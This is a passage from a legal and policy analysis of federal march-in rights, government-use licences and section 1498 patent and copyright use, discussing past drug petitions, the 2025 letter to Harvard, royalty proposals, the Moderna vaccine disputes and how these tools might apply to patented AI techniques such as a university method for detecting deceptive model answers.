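The public-use ground depends on a federal regulation, so a state law or a voluntary standard would not count. No federal regulation now requires AI developers to test their models for deception.

If a federal agency did adopt a testing rule, the rule would not have to name the university's method. NIST suggests asking whether a regulation expressly requires an invention or "in practice" effectively requires it. In its car radio example, a regulation requires new cars to exchange safety messages, and one company owns technology essential for doing so. The company refuses to license any manufacturer and insists it can supply the whole industry. NIST suggests that the agency look for other ways to comply and ask about the company's plans, perhaps setting targets the company must meet to avoid a march-in.

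A regulator can therefore affect how strong this ground is through how it writes the rule. A rule that prescribed the university's technique would make a strong case for march-in, but it could quickly become outdated. A rule that required developers to detect a certain proportion of deceptive answers by any method would suit AI better, but the firm could then point to other ways of complying. If the regulator already knows that only one method works, it should talk to the agency that funded that method before the rule takes effect. Otherwise, developers could face a compliance deadline while an appeal still held up their licences.

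### The missing manufacturing clause

A university that exclusively licenses a testing method could easily forget to get the usual promise of US manufacture, since a test doesn't seem like a manufactured product. The agency might then have a ground for march-in that it could prove from the contract. The university could argue that the method yields no product to manufacture, but the rule requires the promise before anyone makes anything.

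This would give the agency some leverage but probably not a licence. NIST's example is a university that licenses an Alzheimer's drug to a Swiss company without the clause. NIST says the omission would favour march-in if nobody fixed it, but that the agency should consider whether the parties could amend the licence. The university in Case A could amend its licence quickly.

### What the new licence would leave out

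March-in applies only to subject inventions. If a product needs several patents and only one covers a subject invention, NIST considers that a likely reason not to march in, because a new licensee would still need permission to use the others.

This is a common problem with drugs. GAO reports that government researchers identified 63 drug products with at least one unexpired patent disclosing federal support, and that only 13 of them had no other patents. An academic study of the 883 new drugs approved from 1985 to 2022 found at least one such patent on 68 of them, but only 18 were covered entirely by such patents. GAO found no similar studies of other industries, so there is no good estimate for AI.

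In Case A, the firm may have patented improvements it developed with its own money. It has probably also written code, collected examples of deceptive answers to calibrate the test and learned what causes false alarms. The agency could not use march-in rights to make the firm share any of this. Even if the original award let the agency require licences to the university's older patents, that provision would not cover the firm's patents. Christian makes a similar distinction in defence research, where the government negotiates for technical data and manufacturing information separately from patents.

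These gaps may matter less for an AI method than for a drug. Engineers could probably rebuild a simple test from the patent in a few weeks, and AI coding tools would help. If the test works on current models only because of the firm's improvements, a new licensee would get an inferior version. The licence could still be valuable, because a developer with its own improvements might need the university's permission to use them. Before starting a proceeding that could last two years, officials should ask a few interested developers and evaluators what they would need besides the patent.

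### Cases B and C

In Case B, a company developed a training method with its own money, so there is no subject invention and no agency can march in. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a separate, privately funded invention does not become a subject invention just because the researcher used an instrument bought earlier with federal money. The rules also exclude arrangements that simply let a company use a government research facility. If the company had tested its method on a national laboratory's supercomputer, that alone would not bring the method under the Act, though the agreement with the laboratory might have its own patent terms.

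If the company has other federal awards and mistakenly reports the method under one of them, NIST's draft would have the agency assume that the method is a subject invention unless the company shows otherwise.

In Case C, officials want to keep a cheaper training algorithm from rivals abroad, and none of the four grounds covers that aim. The statute allows an agency to order an exclusive licence, so in theory it could make the contractor license the algorithm to only one trusted American company. But the agency would first have to prove something like neglect or an unmet safety need, and the march-in section has no provision for cancelling licences the contractor has already granted.

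The manufacturing ground would not help much either. If an exclusive licensee promised to train its models in the United States and then moved the work overseas, the agency could march in and license a second company, but the first could keep using the algorithm unless the contractor ended its licence.

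## Why no agency has completed a march-in

Congress created the march-in power in 1980, but nobody petitioned an agency to use it until 1997. Agencies have received about a dozen petitions since then and have refused all of them, according to GAO. Most went to the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, from people who wanted cheaper drugs or medical devices. The Defense and Energy departments and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, also received some.

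The best-known petitions all concern medicine, and officials would probably turn to them first if someone asked for a licence to an AI technique.

### The petitions that agencies refused

CellPro, a small biotechnology company, sold a device that separated stem cells from bone marrow for cancer patients who needed transplants. Johns Hopkins University held patents on the discovery behind the device, which came from federally funded research. The university's licensee had passed the rights on to Baxter, a large medical company. A court found that CellPro infringed the patents, and in March 1997 CellPro asked the government for a licence. One of its lawyers was Birch Bayh, the former senator for whom the Act is partly named.

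NIH refused five months later. Baxter sold a competing device in Europe and was seeking approval for it in the United States, and NIH accepted this as an effective step towards practical application. Patients would not lose access, because a court order let CellPro keep supplying its device until regulators approved a rival. CellPro lost its appeal in 1998 and went bankrupt. Regulators approved Baxter's device the next year. CellPro had the only approved device in the country when it petitioned, so the case suggests that a licensee can avoid march-in while its own product is still awaiting approval.

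The fight over Norvir, an HIV drug, is closer to what could happen with an AI safety test. Abbott developed Norvir with help from a federal grant. Doctors mostly prescribed it in small doses to strengthen other HIV drugs, including those of Abbott's competitors. In December 2003 Abbott raised Norvir's price about fivefold but did not raise the price of its own combination pill, which contained the same ingredient, so treatments that paired a competitor's drug with Norvir became much more expensive.

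The nonprofit Essential Inventions petitioned NIH in January 2004, and NIH refused that summer. NIH reasoned that Abbott had achieved practical application because the drug was on sale and doctors were prescribing it. It did not consider march-in an appropriate way to control prices, which it left to Congress, and it referred complaints about competition to the Federal Trade Commission. Campaigners petitioned again in 2012 and asked for a general rule that agencies should march in when Americans pay more for a drug than people in other rich countries. NIH refused in 2013 for much the same reasons.

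An AI company with the exclusive licence to a safety test could copy Abbott's strategy by running the test on its own models for free and charging rivals heavily to use it. If the funding agency followed NIH's reasoning, it would probably tell the rivals to complain to the competition authorities.

The Fabrazyme petition involved a real shortage. The drug treats Fabry disease, a rare inherited disorder that damages the kidneys and heart. Its patent came from NIH-funded work at the Mount Sinai School of Medicine, and Genzyme was the only company selling the drug in the United States. In 2009 a virus contaminated Genzyme's factory, and the company had to ration the drug. In August 2010, three patients on reduced doses petitioned for march-in.

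NIH refused that December. Another manufacturer would have needed years of testing and regulatory approval, and NIH expected Genzyme to restore its supply before then. No company had come forward with a workable plan to make the drug under a new licence. NIH asked for regular reports on the shortage and left open the possibility of acting if such a company appeared. Genzyme recovered more slowly than it had predicted, and supply did not return to normal until about 2012.

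Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug, was the subject of several march-in petitions between 2016 and 2021. It came from research at the University of California under grants from NIH and the Defense Department. GAO reports that it could cost as much as $178,000 a year without insurance, and one person GAO interviewed put the price in other rich countries at $30,000 to $57,000. The petitioners argued that, at the American price, Xtandi was not available on "reasonable terms", which the Act's definition of practical application requires.

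Both departments refused. In its last decision, in March 2023, the health department said that Xtandi was widely available and doubted that marching in would lower the price, because the procedure is slow and the patents had little time left. The second reason had some merit, but the three patents, which expire between May 2026 and August 2027, had about a decade left when campaigners first petitioned. In 2025 the government chose Xtandi for price negotiations under Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, with the new price due to take effect in 2027. Congress had created that negotiating power in 2022 specifically to deal with drug prices.

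Given these refusals, a petition about a drug has very little chance of success. Agencies say the owner has done enough if patients can get the drug, and if they can't, a second manufacturer is unlikely to win approval in time to help. A petition would have the best chance with a product that people need and can't get, and that another supplier could provide quickly. That combination is rare in medicine but fairly easy to imagine in software, because an AI developer licensed to run a patented test does not have to build a factory or wait for a regulator.

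### Whether the threat works without being used

Several people told GAO that march-in is valuable because it gives agencies leverage over owners who neglect an invention. Officials at NIH, NASA and the Defense Department said much the same to GAO in 2009.

The petitions offer some support for this. The court let CellPro's device stay on the market while its petition was pending. Abbott kept the old Norvir price for government programmes that served many HIV patients. Genzyme and Mount Sinai had to account to NIH for the shortage.

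But in each case the owner faced other pressures besides the petition. A judge would have hesitated to take away the only approved device for cancer patients even without a petition. Doctors, patient groups and state officials were all attacking Abbott over Norvir, and Genzyme was losing sales every month that its factory could not meet demand. Owners kept what mattered most to them. CellPro got no lasting licence, Abbott's price increase stayed in place for private buyers, and Genzyme faced no new competitor under Mount Sinai's patent.

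March-in may have more effect than the petitions show, because an agency that settles a problem by phone leaves no public record. Universities also deal with idle licences through milestones in their licence agreements, and one university official told GAO that the university rarely has to remind licensees of them. It is hard to tell whether universities set these milestones because of march-in or because idle licences earn no royalties.

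A threat to march in also loses force when the company expects the agency to back down. After agencies have refused a dozen times to march in, a company's lawyers can reasonably advise it to wait. An official who wants to use march-in as leverage in Case A would need to show some willingness to act, for example by naming a developer that is ready to take the licence and sending the formal request for consultation.

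### The fight over price

The most serious recent attempt to change agencies' approach concerned price, and the government has argued both sides of that issue in the last six years. In January 2021, at the end of the first Trump administration, NIST proposed a rule barring agencies from marching in solely because of a product's price. NIST received over 81,000 comments on the proposal. President Biden then asked NIST to consider dropping it, and NIST left it out of the final rule in March 2023.

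That December, NIST published draft guidance that would let agencies consider price under two of the four grounds. Under practical application, an agency could ask whether the price or other terms were unreasonable. Under health or safety, it could ask whether the owner was exploiting a need with an extreme and unjustified price, such as a sudden increase after a disaster. NIST did not define an unreasonable price. Only two of the draft's eight examples discuss price, one on water purification and one on respirator masks. None of the three drug examples does, although drug prices had caused most of the argument.

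GAO counted 51,762 comments that took a side, and about 91 per cent supported the draft. But 98 per cent of the comments followed one of nine templates, and a single template in favour accounted for 42,587 of them. Of the 1,022 comments that people wrote themselves, 656 (64 per cent) were in favour. Neither the 91 nor the 64 per cent measures what Americans in general think, because commenters choose to take part.

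All 52 universities that commented opposed the draft. They mostly argued that companies would be less willing to license inventions if an agency might later object to the price. Universities know firsthand how licensing negotiations go, but they also earn royalties from the system the draft would change. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a group of students and recent graduates, supported the draft.

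The disagreement about what the Act means is older. Bayh and his co-sponsor, Senator Bob Dole, wrote to the *Washington Post* in 2002 that they had not intended the government to set prices under their law. Supporters of the draft answer that the law's words count for more than its sponsors' later recollections, and that the Act requires benefits to be available "on reasonable terms". Price is plainly one of the terms of a sale, so this seems the better reading, but it leaves open how high a price must be to be unreasonable.

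NIST revised the draft several times in 2024, after more rounds of comments from other agencies. Some officials disagreed with including price, even in departments that had helped write the draft. NIST officials told GAO they had no timetable because agencies and outside groups had not reached enough consensus, and because priorities had changed with the new administration in January 2025. The law firm Hogan Lovells' overview, *Renewed focus on Bayh-Dole and federally funded inventions*, treats the draft as having gone no further. Zhang reports that the Trump administration had not withdrawn it by October 2025, although the Bayh-Dole Coalition had asked the president to do so that March.

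If the firm in Case A refuses to license its AI technique to any competitor, the agency can object without judging a price and so avoid most of this dispute. If the firm instead offers everyone a licence at $20 million a year, the agency has the same problem NIH had with Norvir, and there is no settled guidance for solving it.

### The letter to Harvard

In August 2025 the Trump administration threatened a march-in that no one had petitioned for. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Harvard University on 8 August and posted the letter on X. He alleged that Harvard had failed to disclose inventions and elect title on time, to follow the rule on American manufacture, and to take effective steps towards practical application. He said Commerce was starting the march-in process and would take title to inventions that Harvard had not properly disclosed or claimed. Harvard had until 5 September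 to list every patent that came from federal research grants and prove its compliance.

Only the agency that funded an invention can march in on it, according to *March-In Rights Revisited*, a newsletter from the law firm Quarles. Commerce funds some research, for example through NIST, but NIH is by far the largest federal supporter of Harvard's research. Commerce writes the rules under the Act, but that does not let it enforce other agencies' grants.

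Lutnick also skipped the consultation that must come first and announced a conclusion and an investigation together. JD Supra calls it paradoxical to decide that Harvard had broken the rules and then ask for the information that would show whether it had. Quarles adds that universities already report most of this information through iEdison, the government's database of funded inventions, so the purpose may have been to pressure Harvard publicly.

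The context supports that reading, since the administration had frozen Harvard's federal funding in April and Harvard was suing over the freeze. Lisa Ouellette, a law professor at Stanford, told Higher Ed Dive that there was "no articulation of any legal theory". She also doubted that taking patents would punish Harvard effectively, because many universities make no money on theirs. Even some supporters of more frequent march-ins objected. Justin Mendoza of Universities Allied for Essential Medicines thought a march-in could be justified for a particular drug that was overpriced or in short supply, but found nothing so specific in the letter.

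The strongest part of Lutnick's case was the threat to take title, because the government would need to prove only a missed deadline, not any of the four march-in grounds. Whether Harvard missed one depends on the records for each invention, and Lutnick did not identify any invention in the letter. The other two allegations would also have to be proved patent by patent.

If the government did act, Harvard could argue that this took private property without the compensation the Constitution requires. *From Technology Transfer to Takings Clause*, by the law firm MBHB, sets out how a court might analyse this claim. The claim would be stronger if the government took title, because Harvard would lose the patent entirely. Forced non-exclusive licences would leave Harvard with something, so a court would weigh the economic loss, whether Harvard had reasonably relied on the government's inaction,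 and whether the government had singled it out. MBHB thinks all three considerations favour Harvard.

The government's best answer is that Harvard agreed to these conditions when it accepted federal funding. That argument seems strong for an ordinary march-in, where an agency follows its own procedure and licenses a neglected invention. It is weaker if the agency ignores the procedure, since Harvard also agreed to that.

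GAO reported in February 2026 that no agency had ever used its march-in power. JD Supra found no public information on the status of Lutnick's demand. Harvard and the administration are still in court over other matters. *3 Takeaways From the Harvard v. Trump Appeal Hearings* (Moody, 2026) describes two hearings that October, about research funding and the enrolment of foreign students.

The episode may make a legitimate march-in harder. A university that receives a notice about an AI technique can now suggest that the agency is punishing it for something else. The agency could answer that charge more easily if it had applied the same standard to other universities and could name the developers that need the technique.

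### Half the royalties, or a share in the company

Commerce Secretary Lutnick's larger aim was to get money back for the government. In August 2025 he spoke of seeking part ownership of universities' new patents (Osman, 2025, *Commerce Seeks Stake In Patent Ownership For University Inventions*). By September he was instead seeking half of universities' patent income. He planned to make agreements with a few universities first and then a "master deal" for the rest.

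The case for giving the government a share of the profits is that taxpayers pay for the research. Lutnick complained that universities and scientists get the patents while the government gets no return. The Act gave the government none of what Stanford earned from its Google shares, for example. A private investor who paid for all of a company's research would expect a share of the profits.

Chan and Tierney (2026), in *Is the government's claim to university patent royalties a better deal*, are more sympathetic to the proposal than most lawyers who have written about it. They see a possible common interest between the government and universities, since both would benefit from strong, enforceable university patents.

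Opponents say the sums are small. IPWatchdog's *Secretary Lutnick's Royalty Grab* (2026) estimates that the government's half would raise at most $1.8 billion a year, less than 0.1 per cent of the $2 trillion deficit that Lutnick said it would help to close. It compares this with more than $6 billion a year in federal tax from the economic activity that university licensing generates.

That comparison is inconclusive because the government would not lose all the tax. On these figures, the levy would lose the government money overall only if it reduced licensing and the resulting activity by more than about 23 per cent. Nobody has good evidence on how large the reduction would be. Almost all the members surveyed by the Bayh-Dole Coalition (2025) said the proposal would do harm, but the membership includes the universities and companies that would have to pay. The AAU (2025), an association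 of leading research universities, calls the proposal an "innovation tax".

An ordinary grant that sent half the patent income to the Treasury would also be hard to reconcile with the Act, which requires universities to share royalties with inventors and, after expenses, to spend the rest on research or education. The government has more freedom in an other transaction agreement, to which the Act does not automatically apply. In a broad call for research proposals on 24 September 2025, NIST warned that winners might have to pay royalties or otherwise share revenue with Commerce (Physics Today's *FYI science policy briefs*, 2025, gives the date). Lutnick told senators in February 2026 that a separate idea, charging owners a fee based on the value of their patents, was "not going anywhere", according to UC Irvine's *Fed Update*.

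By the autumn of 2026 the debate had shifted to whether the government should run its research like a venture capital fund. Such a fund buys shares in many young companies, expects most of them to fail, and makes its money from the few that succeed. The appeal is that the government would share in the successes and could fund the inventions it most wanted to see in use. It already took a stake of about a tenth in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025.

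Joseph Allen, who worked on the Act as a Senate aide and now runs the Bayh-Dole Coalition, calls the idea "profoundly bad" in *Abandoning Bayh-Dole Endangers U.S. Innovation* (2026). In the coalition's *Bayh-Dole Bulletin*, he described calls to replace the Act as a return to "Washington micro-management" of inventions. The pre-1980 record gives his criticism some weight, but as So and colleagues pointed out, the figures on unused government patents are a poor guide to what government ownership achieves.

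Both proposals would create a conflict of interest for an agency that wanted a technique to spread. In Case A, an agency with half the royalties, or with shares in the firm, would lose money by forcing the firm to accept competitors. It could still do so, but officials would have to explain why they had reduced the return the arrangement was meant to produce. An agency that mainly wants wide use should avoid taking a financial stake that depends on exclusivity.

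### Would investors stop investing?

The main argument against ever marching in is that companies will not pay to develop an invention if a competitor can then get the same licence. Critics of government ownership made this argument before 1980. C4IP (2025), a coalition that campaigns for strong patents, argues that investors will not fund early-stage federal inventions without secure rights.

Opponents argue that a single march-in could do harm far beyond the invention concerned, because investors can't tell which product an official will object to next. Of the 25 opposing comments that GAO sampled at random, 21 said the system depends on reliable expectations. Fourteen of the university comments mentioned the private money that early inventions need. Start-ups would be most exposed, since a young company may own little besides its licence.

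The best reply is that investors have accepted this risk since 1980. Companies have signed thousands of exclusive licences to subject inventions, all of them open to march-in. The grounds are also limited, so a company that develops the invention and makes it available has little to fear. Shelving an invention is not what the Act was meant to encourage. Using the power once on a clear case of neglect might even make investors more certain about its limits, which they can now only guess at.

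But investors may have ignored the risk precisely because agencies always refused to march in. Forty-five years of investment show that people will invest when the power exists and nobody uses it, which leaves open how they would react if an agency did.

The studies GAO reviewed suggest that march-in could affect only a small number of drugs, which weakens the claim by campaigners for lower prices that it could help many patients. Opponents often cite the same studies to show that march-in would achieve little. But if few products are exposed, most investors should also have little reason to worry, unless they expect agencies to exceed their legal limits.

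The closest thing to a test of how companies would react to a march-in is a pricing clause that NIH introduced in 1989. NIH used it to ask companies that worked with government scientists under cooperative research agreements to price the resulting products reasonably. Companies complained, and NIH dropped the clause in 1995, saying that it had driven industry away. The number of agreements then rose sharply, which opponents of march-in treat as evidence that it would drive companies away too. But much of the rise came from a simpler type of agreement for sharing research materials, which NIH introduced at around the same time. The clause also covered only price, so the episode is weak evidence of how companies would react to a march-in over an invention that nobody was using.

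#### What the 2026 economic study measures

Supporters of the Act can point to a newer study, the Bayh-Dole Coalition's *Measuring the Impact of American Innovation* (2026). It reports that from 1996 to 2025, licensing of federally supported inventions from universities and nonprofits contributed as much as $1.7 trillion to American GDP and 7.6 million job-years. A job-year is one person employed for one year, so the total averages about 250,000 jobs at any time. Palmer (2026), in *Commercialized Federal Research Has Generated Trillions, Study Finds*, reports that $288 billion of the GDP contribution was added in the years 2021 to 2025.

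The Coalition, whose members include universities, companies and venture capital investors, sponsored the study and published it while campaigning against changes to the Act. Vital Transformation, a consulting firm, did the analysis using AUTM's surveys of university licensing. The analysis extended a 2022 study that AUTM and a biotechnology trade group had commissioned.

The 2022 study estimated licensees' sales from the royalties that universities reported. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed royalty rate. Royalties of $1 million imply $50 million of product sales at a rate of 2 per cent, but only $10 million at 10 per cent. The researchers then used standard economic tables to estimate how much activity those sales supported among suppliers and workers. The headline totals, which are worded "as much as", would be much lower at a higher assumed rate.

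Palmer notes that the data are self-reported and that the study describes its totals as probably too low. They may be, because not every institution answers the survey and some inventions spread without earning royalties. But they could also be too high, because the method counts all sales of a licensed product, even if customers would otherwise have bought a similar one. It also credits licensing with sales that might have happened if the university had published the invention instead, as with some software.

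These figures do not measure the effect of march-in, because no agency used it in any of the years they cover. They show that something valuable could be lost if march-in seriously reduced licensing, but not whether it would do so. They also do not show how profitable licensing is for universities. According to the *Technical Appendix* from NCSES, the federal centre for science statistics, most universities do not fully recover the cost of running their licensing offices. The only firm conclusion available is GAO's, that the effects of march-in remain hypothetical until an agency tries it.

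In AI, a forced licence on a university's testing method would probably deter investors in a start-up founded to sell that method much more than investors in the largest frontier companies, which raise money on the strength of their models, computing power and customers. If the start-up's investors withdrew, the patent might become widely available, but the company turning the method into a reliable tool might fail. The agency could reduce that risk by leaving the start-up the exclusive right to sell testing software, as the model licence clause for Case A allows.

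### What a first march-in on AI would need

GAO does not list the National Science Foundation, which pays for much university computer science, among the agencies that have received a petition. If the foundation funded the method in Case A, its officials would have no experience of their own with petitions. NIH's refusals would not bind them, but they would need to explain why their case was different.

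Speed is the easiest difference to prove. Petitioners in Case A should include several developers or evaluators that can show they would run the test within weeks of getting a licence, ideally with a working version they have built for research. In 2010, NIH could say that no company was ready to make Fabrazyme. But a willing supplier isn't enough. A Canadian manufacturer offered to make Xtandi cheaply, and NIH still refused to march in because patients could already get the drug.

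The petitioners would therefore also need evidence that developers can't get the test on workable terms. The most convincing evidence would be written refusals from the firm and any conditions that stop evaluators from publishing. If the firm already offers a testing service at a price most developers can afford, NIH's answers on Norvir and Xtandi suggest that the agency would refuse the petition. No agency has ruled on whether a service run by a competitor is an adequate substitute for a licence.

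Petitioners should also file early. The health department took more than a year to answer the last Xtandi petition and then gave the patents' short remaining life as a reason to refuse. An agency could refuse a petition over an AI method for a similar reason if the method were close to becoming outdated.

The best first case for a march-in might be a company that buys the exclusive licence to a federally funded method, stops developing it and refuses to let anyone else use it, while three developers ask for licences. This is less dramatic than a monopoly on the only way to test a dangerous model, but the agency would not have to judge a price or predict a catastrophe, and investors in companies that use their licences would have little reason for alarm. The university might well end the exclusive licence itself after the agency's first letter. The developers would then get the method without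 the agency completing a march-in.

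## The government's own right to use inventions and software

In Case A, the government already has a licence to the university's detection method, so the funding agency can use the method itself without marching in. An agency can rely on that licence without a petition, a hearing or any finding that the owner has done something wrong. It can also have its suppliers use the method, so federal purchasing is one possible way to spread it.

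### What the licence covers

The Bayh-Dole Act makes the government-use licence irrevocable, so the university can't cancel it during a dispute. The firm in Case A took its exclusive licence subject to the government's rights, so it can't object to the government's use.

The agency may "practice or have practiced" the invention "for or on behalf of the United States". The words "have practiced", which let contractors use the invention for the agency, matter most because agencies buy most of their technology and few could build an AI monitoring system themselves.

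The government relied on the licence in a patent dispute over laboratory mice. Researchers at the University of South Florida bred mice that developed signs of Alzheimer's disease unusually early, and the university patented the method. A government contractor later made and used such mice with the government's authorisation. The university sued the government in 2015, and the government answered that NIH money had helped pay for the invention.

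In *University of South Florida, Board of Trustees v. The United States*, Judge Campbell-Smith (2022) found that the government had a licence to the invention and owed the university nothing. NIH had awarded the grant to the Mayo Clinic, where the inventors had taken jobs, but some of the laboratory work stayed in Florida. The first proof that the mice worked came in April 1997, seven months before the two institutions signed the subcontract that passed on the money. The university said it had paid for everything until then, but the judge found from payroll records that the grant had been paying a scientist in the Florida laboratory since October 1996.

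The Federal Circuit upheld the decision in February 2024. As the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *Federal Circuit Hints at the Scope of Government's License Rights* (2024), the Act can cover work that researchers did before anyone signed the funding agreement. AI laboratories also start projects before the paperwork is ready, so a university can't assume that its early results are free of the licence. But the government has to prove that the work is connected to the funding agreement, and this dispute took more than eight years to resolve. The agency in Case A would avoid this argument because the university has already reported its method as a subject invention.

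### Suppliers and their other customers

Ardizzone notes some debate over whether anyone except the government can use an invention under the licence. The Act's wording and the mouse case leave little doubt that a supplier can do so when doing an agency's own work. It is less clear whether the licence covers products that the government buys and passes on to the public. Campaigners for cheaper medicines have asked agencies to use the licence to have generic drugs made for federal health programmes, so far without success.

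The vaccine maker Moderna tried a similar argument as a defendant. Northwestern University (2026) accuses it of infringing patents on lipid nanoparticles, the fatty particles that carry a vaccine's genetic material into cells. Moderna argued in its defence that the university had licensed the patents to the federal government, which bought the vaccine. The court rejected this defence, according to Law360's *Northwestern's IP License With Feds Doesn't Protect Moderna*.

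A company that serves its own private customers has a much weaker claim. If an AI developer runs the university's method on a chatbot sold to banks, it is working for itself and the banks, even if it also has a federal contract. If this counted as work for the government, any company that sold something to the government could use every federally funded invention for free, and universities would struggle to sell exclusive licences.

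### Using any patent and paying for it

The government has no free licence to the privately funded training method in Case B. It can still use the method under section 1498, a statute that covers every US patent. If the government or its contractor uses a patented invention without permission, the owner can sue only the United States, in the Court of Federal Claims, for "reasonable and entire compensation", and no court can order the work to stop.

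The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for United States as Amicus Curiae* (2026) traces the statute to 1910, when Congress first let patent owners sue the government for using their inventions. In 1918 the Supreme Court held that owners could still sue a shipbuilder making destroyers for the Navy. Congress amended the law that year to protect contractors, so they could fill wartime orders without worrying about patents.

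A contractor has this protection if it acts "for the Government" and with the government's "authorization or consent". Agencies usually give consent through a standard clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main federal purchasing rules. The ordinary version covers patented features of the products an agency accepts, and methods the contractor must use to follow the contract's specifications or the contracting officer's written instructions. A broader version, mostly for research contracts, covers any patented invention used to do the work.

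The difference matters if an agency wants a supplier to use somebody else's AI method. If the contract just asks for a reliable model, a supplier that chooses the patented method on its own may not have the government's consent. The agency can fix this by naming the method in the specifications or using the broader clause. The supplier should also check whether it has agreed to reimburse the government for patent claims, which is common when agencies buy commercial products. If it has, the patent owner still can't stop the work, but the supplier may end up paying for the use of the patent.

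#### How a court sets the price

The court usually estimates the royalty that a willing owner and a willing user would have agreed on, and adds compensation for the delay in payment. An ordinary court can award triple damages for deliberate infringement, but this court doesn't. Small firms, nonprofits and independent inventors can sometimes recover their legal costs.

Courts treat the government's use as a taking of property, so they focus on what the owner lost rather than what the government saved. Suppose a national laboratory uses the method in Case B to train a weather model and saves $10 million in computing costs. If the company has licensed the method to others for about $1 million per training run, its compensation would probably be much closer to $1 million than to $10 million. If it has never licensed the method, experts for each side would argue over what fee the company and the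 government would have negotiated.

A competitor with a contract to train the weather model could use the method for that job, but it would still need the company's permission to use the method to train its own commercial models. If the contract let the competitor keep and sell the weather model, the company could argue that the training was not really for the government.

#### Cipro in 2001

The option to use section 1498 can help the government bargain. After the anthrax attacks of October 2001, health officials wanted a large stockpile of Cipro, an antibiotic that Bayer sold under patent. Health Secretary Tommy Thompson raised the possibility of buying generic versions instead. Bayer then cut its price to the government from $1.77 to 95 cents a tablet for an order of 100 million, and the government never had to override the patent.

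The size of the order and the public alarm probably helped too. But the threat was more credible than most march-in petitions because the government was the customer and other manufacturers could make the drug. An agency that wanted to use a patented AI method in its own systems would be in a similar position if a second supplier had a working version.

### The dispute over Covid vaccines

The Federal Circuit is now considering how far section 1498 protects suppliers. In August 2020 the Army agreed to buy Moderna's Covid vaccine under a contract that included the broad consent clause. According to the court opinion in Arbutus Biopharma's *Form 8-K* (2026), the government bought just over 500 million doses for about $8.2 billion. Arbutus and its licensee Genevant sued Moderna in Delaware in 2022 over patents on the particles in the vaccine.

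In February 2026 Judge Joshua Wolson ruled that the government had consented to any infringement, but that most of the doses were not "for the Government" because they went to the public. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *Order* (2026) allows the section 1498 defence only for the roughly 6 million doses that went directly to government employees, which left Moderna open to claims over the other 494 million.

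The companies settled the following month. Moderna agreed to pay $950 million and could owe up to $1.3 billion more if it loses its appeal on section 1498, Bloomberg's *Moderna Vaccine Patent Deal Sets Up High-Stakes Immunity Appeal* (2026) reports. The extra payment would be about $2.60 for each of the 494 million doses, compared with the roughly $16 the government paid per dose. A supplier facing that much liability would charge more, or might refuse the contract, if it couldn't count on the government's protection.

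#### Benefit or recipient

The U.S. Department of Justice supports Moderna. It says the Federal Circuit has always asked whether the government benefited from the use, and that a government buying vaccines to fight a pandemic plainly benefits. It also says Judge Wolson's reading leads to an odd result. If the government had made the vaccine in its own factory and given it away, the patent owners could have sued only the government, but under the ruling they can sue the supplier because the government bought the vaccine instead.

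The government's best precedent for software is *Advanced Software Design* (2009). Regional Federal Reserve Banks, which are partly private, hired a company to supply software that detected forged Treasury cheques. The Treasury was not a party to the contract and didn't run the software. The Federal Circuit still held that the work was for the government, because the government had an interest in preventing fraud and saved money on investigations.

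The patent owners answer that the American people received the vaccines and that courts should read section 1498 narrowly, because it makes taxpayers liable. In the International Center for Law & Economics' *Amicus Brief*, a group of former judges and scholars adds that a private transaction isn't "for the Government" merely because the government subsidises it.

The Justice Department seems to have the better argument about the vaccines, since the Army ordered them, owned them and decided what to do with them. The scholars' point is stronger where the government only pays. In *Larson* (1992), for instance, a court held that doctors who used patented splints were not working for the government just because federal health programmes covered the cost.

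The Federal Circuit heard the appeal in November 2026. One judge repeatedly asked why Moderna's vaccine work was not "for the government", according to Law360's *In Moderna Row, Fed. Circ. Mulls What's 'For The Government'*. The court had not announced a decision by early December.

For now, patent owners can sue the government and a private company in separate courts if they sue the government first. In June 2026 the Court of Federal Claims let an owner who had done so continue its case against the government alongside one against Moderna, as Akin Gump's *Warp Speed to Two Forums* explains. If the owner had sued Moderna first, a separate statute would probably have blocked its claim against the government.

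For AI, the appeal matters most when an agency buys a system for other people to use. Section 1498 should protect an agency that buys a monitored AI assistant for its own staff, whichever side wins. If the agency instead buys an AI tutor for schoolchildren or a chatbot that answers taxpayers' questions, the supplier might have no protection under Judge Wolson's reading. The supplier could also have trouble relying on the free licence for a federally funded method, given Moderna's defeat in the Northwestern case.

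### When federal law requires the use

Section 1498 can sometimes protect a private company that has no government contract. In *IRIS v. Japan Airlines* (2014), a patent owner sued an airline over the way it processed electronic passports. Federal law required airlines to examine passports, and the airline couldn't comply without performing the allegedly infringing steps. The Federal Circuit held that the airline was acting for the government and with its consent, so the owner had to sue the United States instead.

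A federal rule on AI testing might have the same effect. If a regulator required developers to test their models for deception, and the method in Case A was the only way to comply, developers could argue that they were using it for the government, as the airline was. The government might not owe compensation, because it already has a free licence to this invention. Every developer covered by the rule could then use the method without a march-in or any negotiation with the firm.

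No court has considered this combination of arguments, so a developer that relied on it would be taking a risk. The rule would have to leave developers no real choice of method, which would make it inflexible. Government approval isn't enough on its own. The Justice Department's brief describes a company that drilled offshore under a federal lease with government-approved methods and still couldn't use section 1498. The regulator could reduce the risk by stating in the rule that the government consents to the use of the patented method. It should also ask the Justice Department to confirm this in court if anyone sues, as the department did for Moderna.

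### Rights in the code

Most AI techniques spread as software, which copyright protects whether or not the underlying method is patented. Another part of section 1498 lets the government copy software without permission, and again the owner can only claim compensation. The Federal Circuit recently threw out a $12.7 million award over unauthorised copies of software for a military health records project, partly because the trial judge had added damages for wilful infringement (Law360's *Fed. Circ. Vacates $12.7M Copyright Award Against Gov't*).

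Section 1498 doesn't oblige anyone to hand over source code. An agency needs data rights to require that, and those rights depend on how it paid for the work. The main rules are 2 CFR 200.315 for grants, FAR 52.227-14 for most civilian research contracts and DFARS 252.227-7014 for defence contracts. Awards under the Small Business Innovation Research programme have their own terms.

| How the agency paid | Its rights in code written with the money | Whom it may share the code with |
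|---|---|---|
| Grant or cooperative agreement | The recipient owns the copyright; the agency has a free licence for "federal purposes" | Anyone it authorises, but only for federal purposes; it can also require a copy in a public repository |
| Civilian contract | Unlimited, unless the contractor has claimed copyright with permission | Anyone; if the contractor has claimed copyright, other agencies and companies working for the government |
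| Defence contract | Unlimited if the government paid for all the development; narrower if the contractor paid for some of it | Anyone if the government paid for everything; if both paid, only users with a government purpose, normally for five years |
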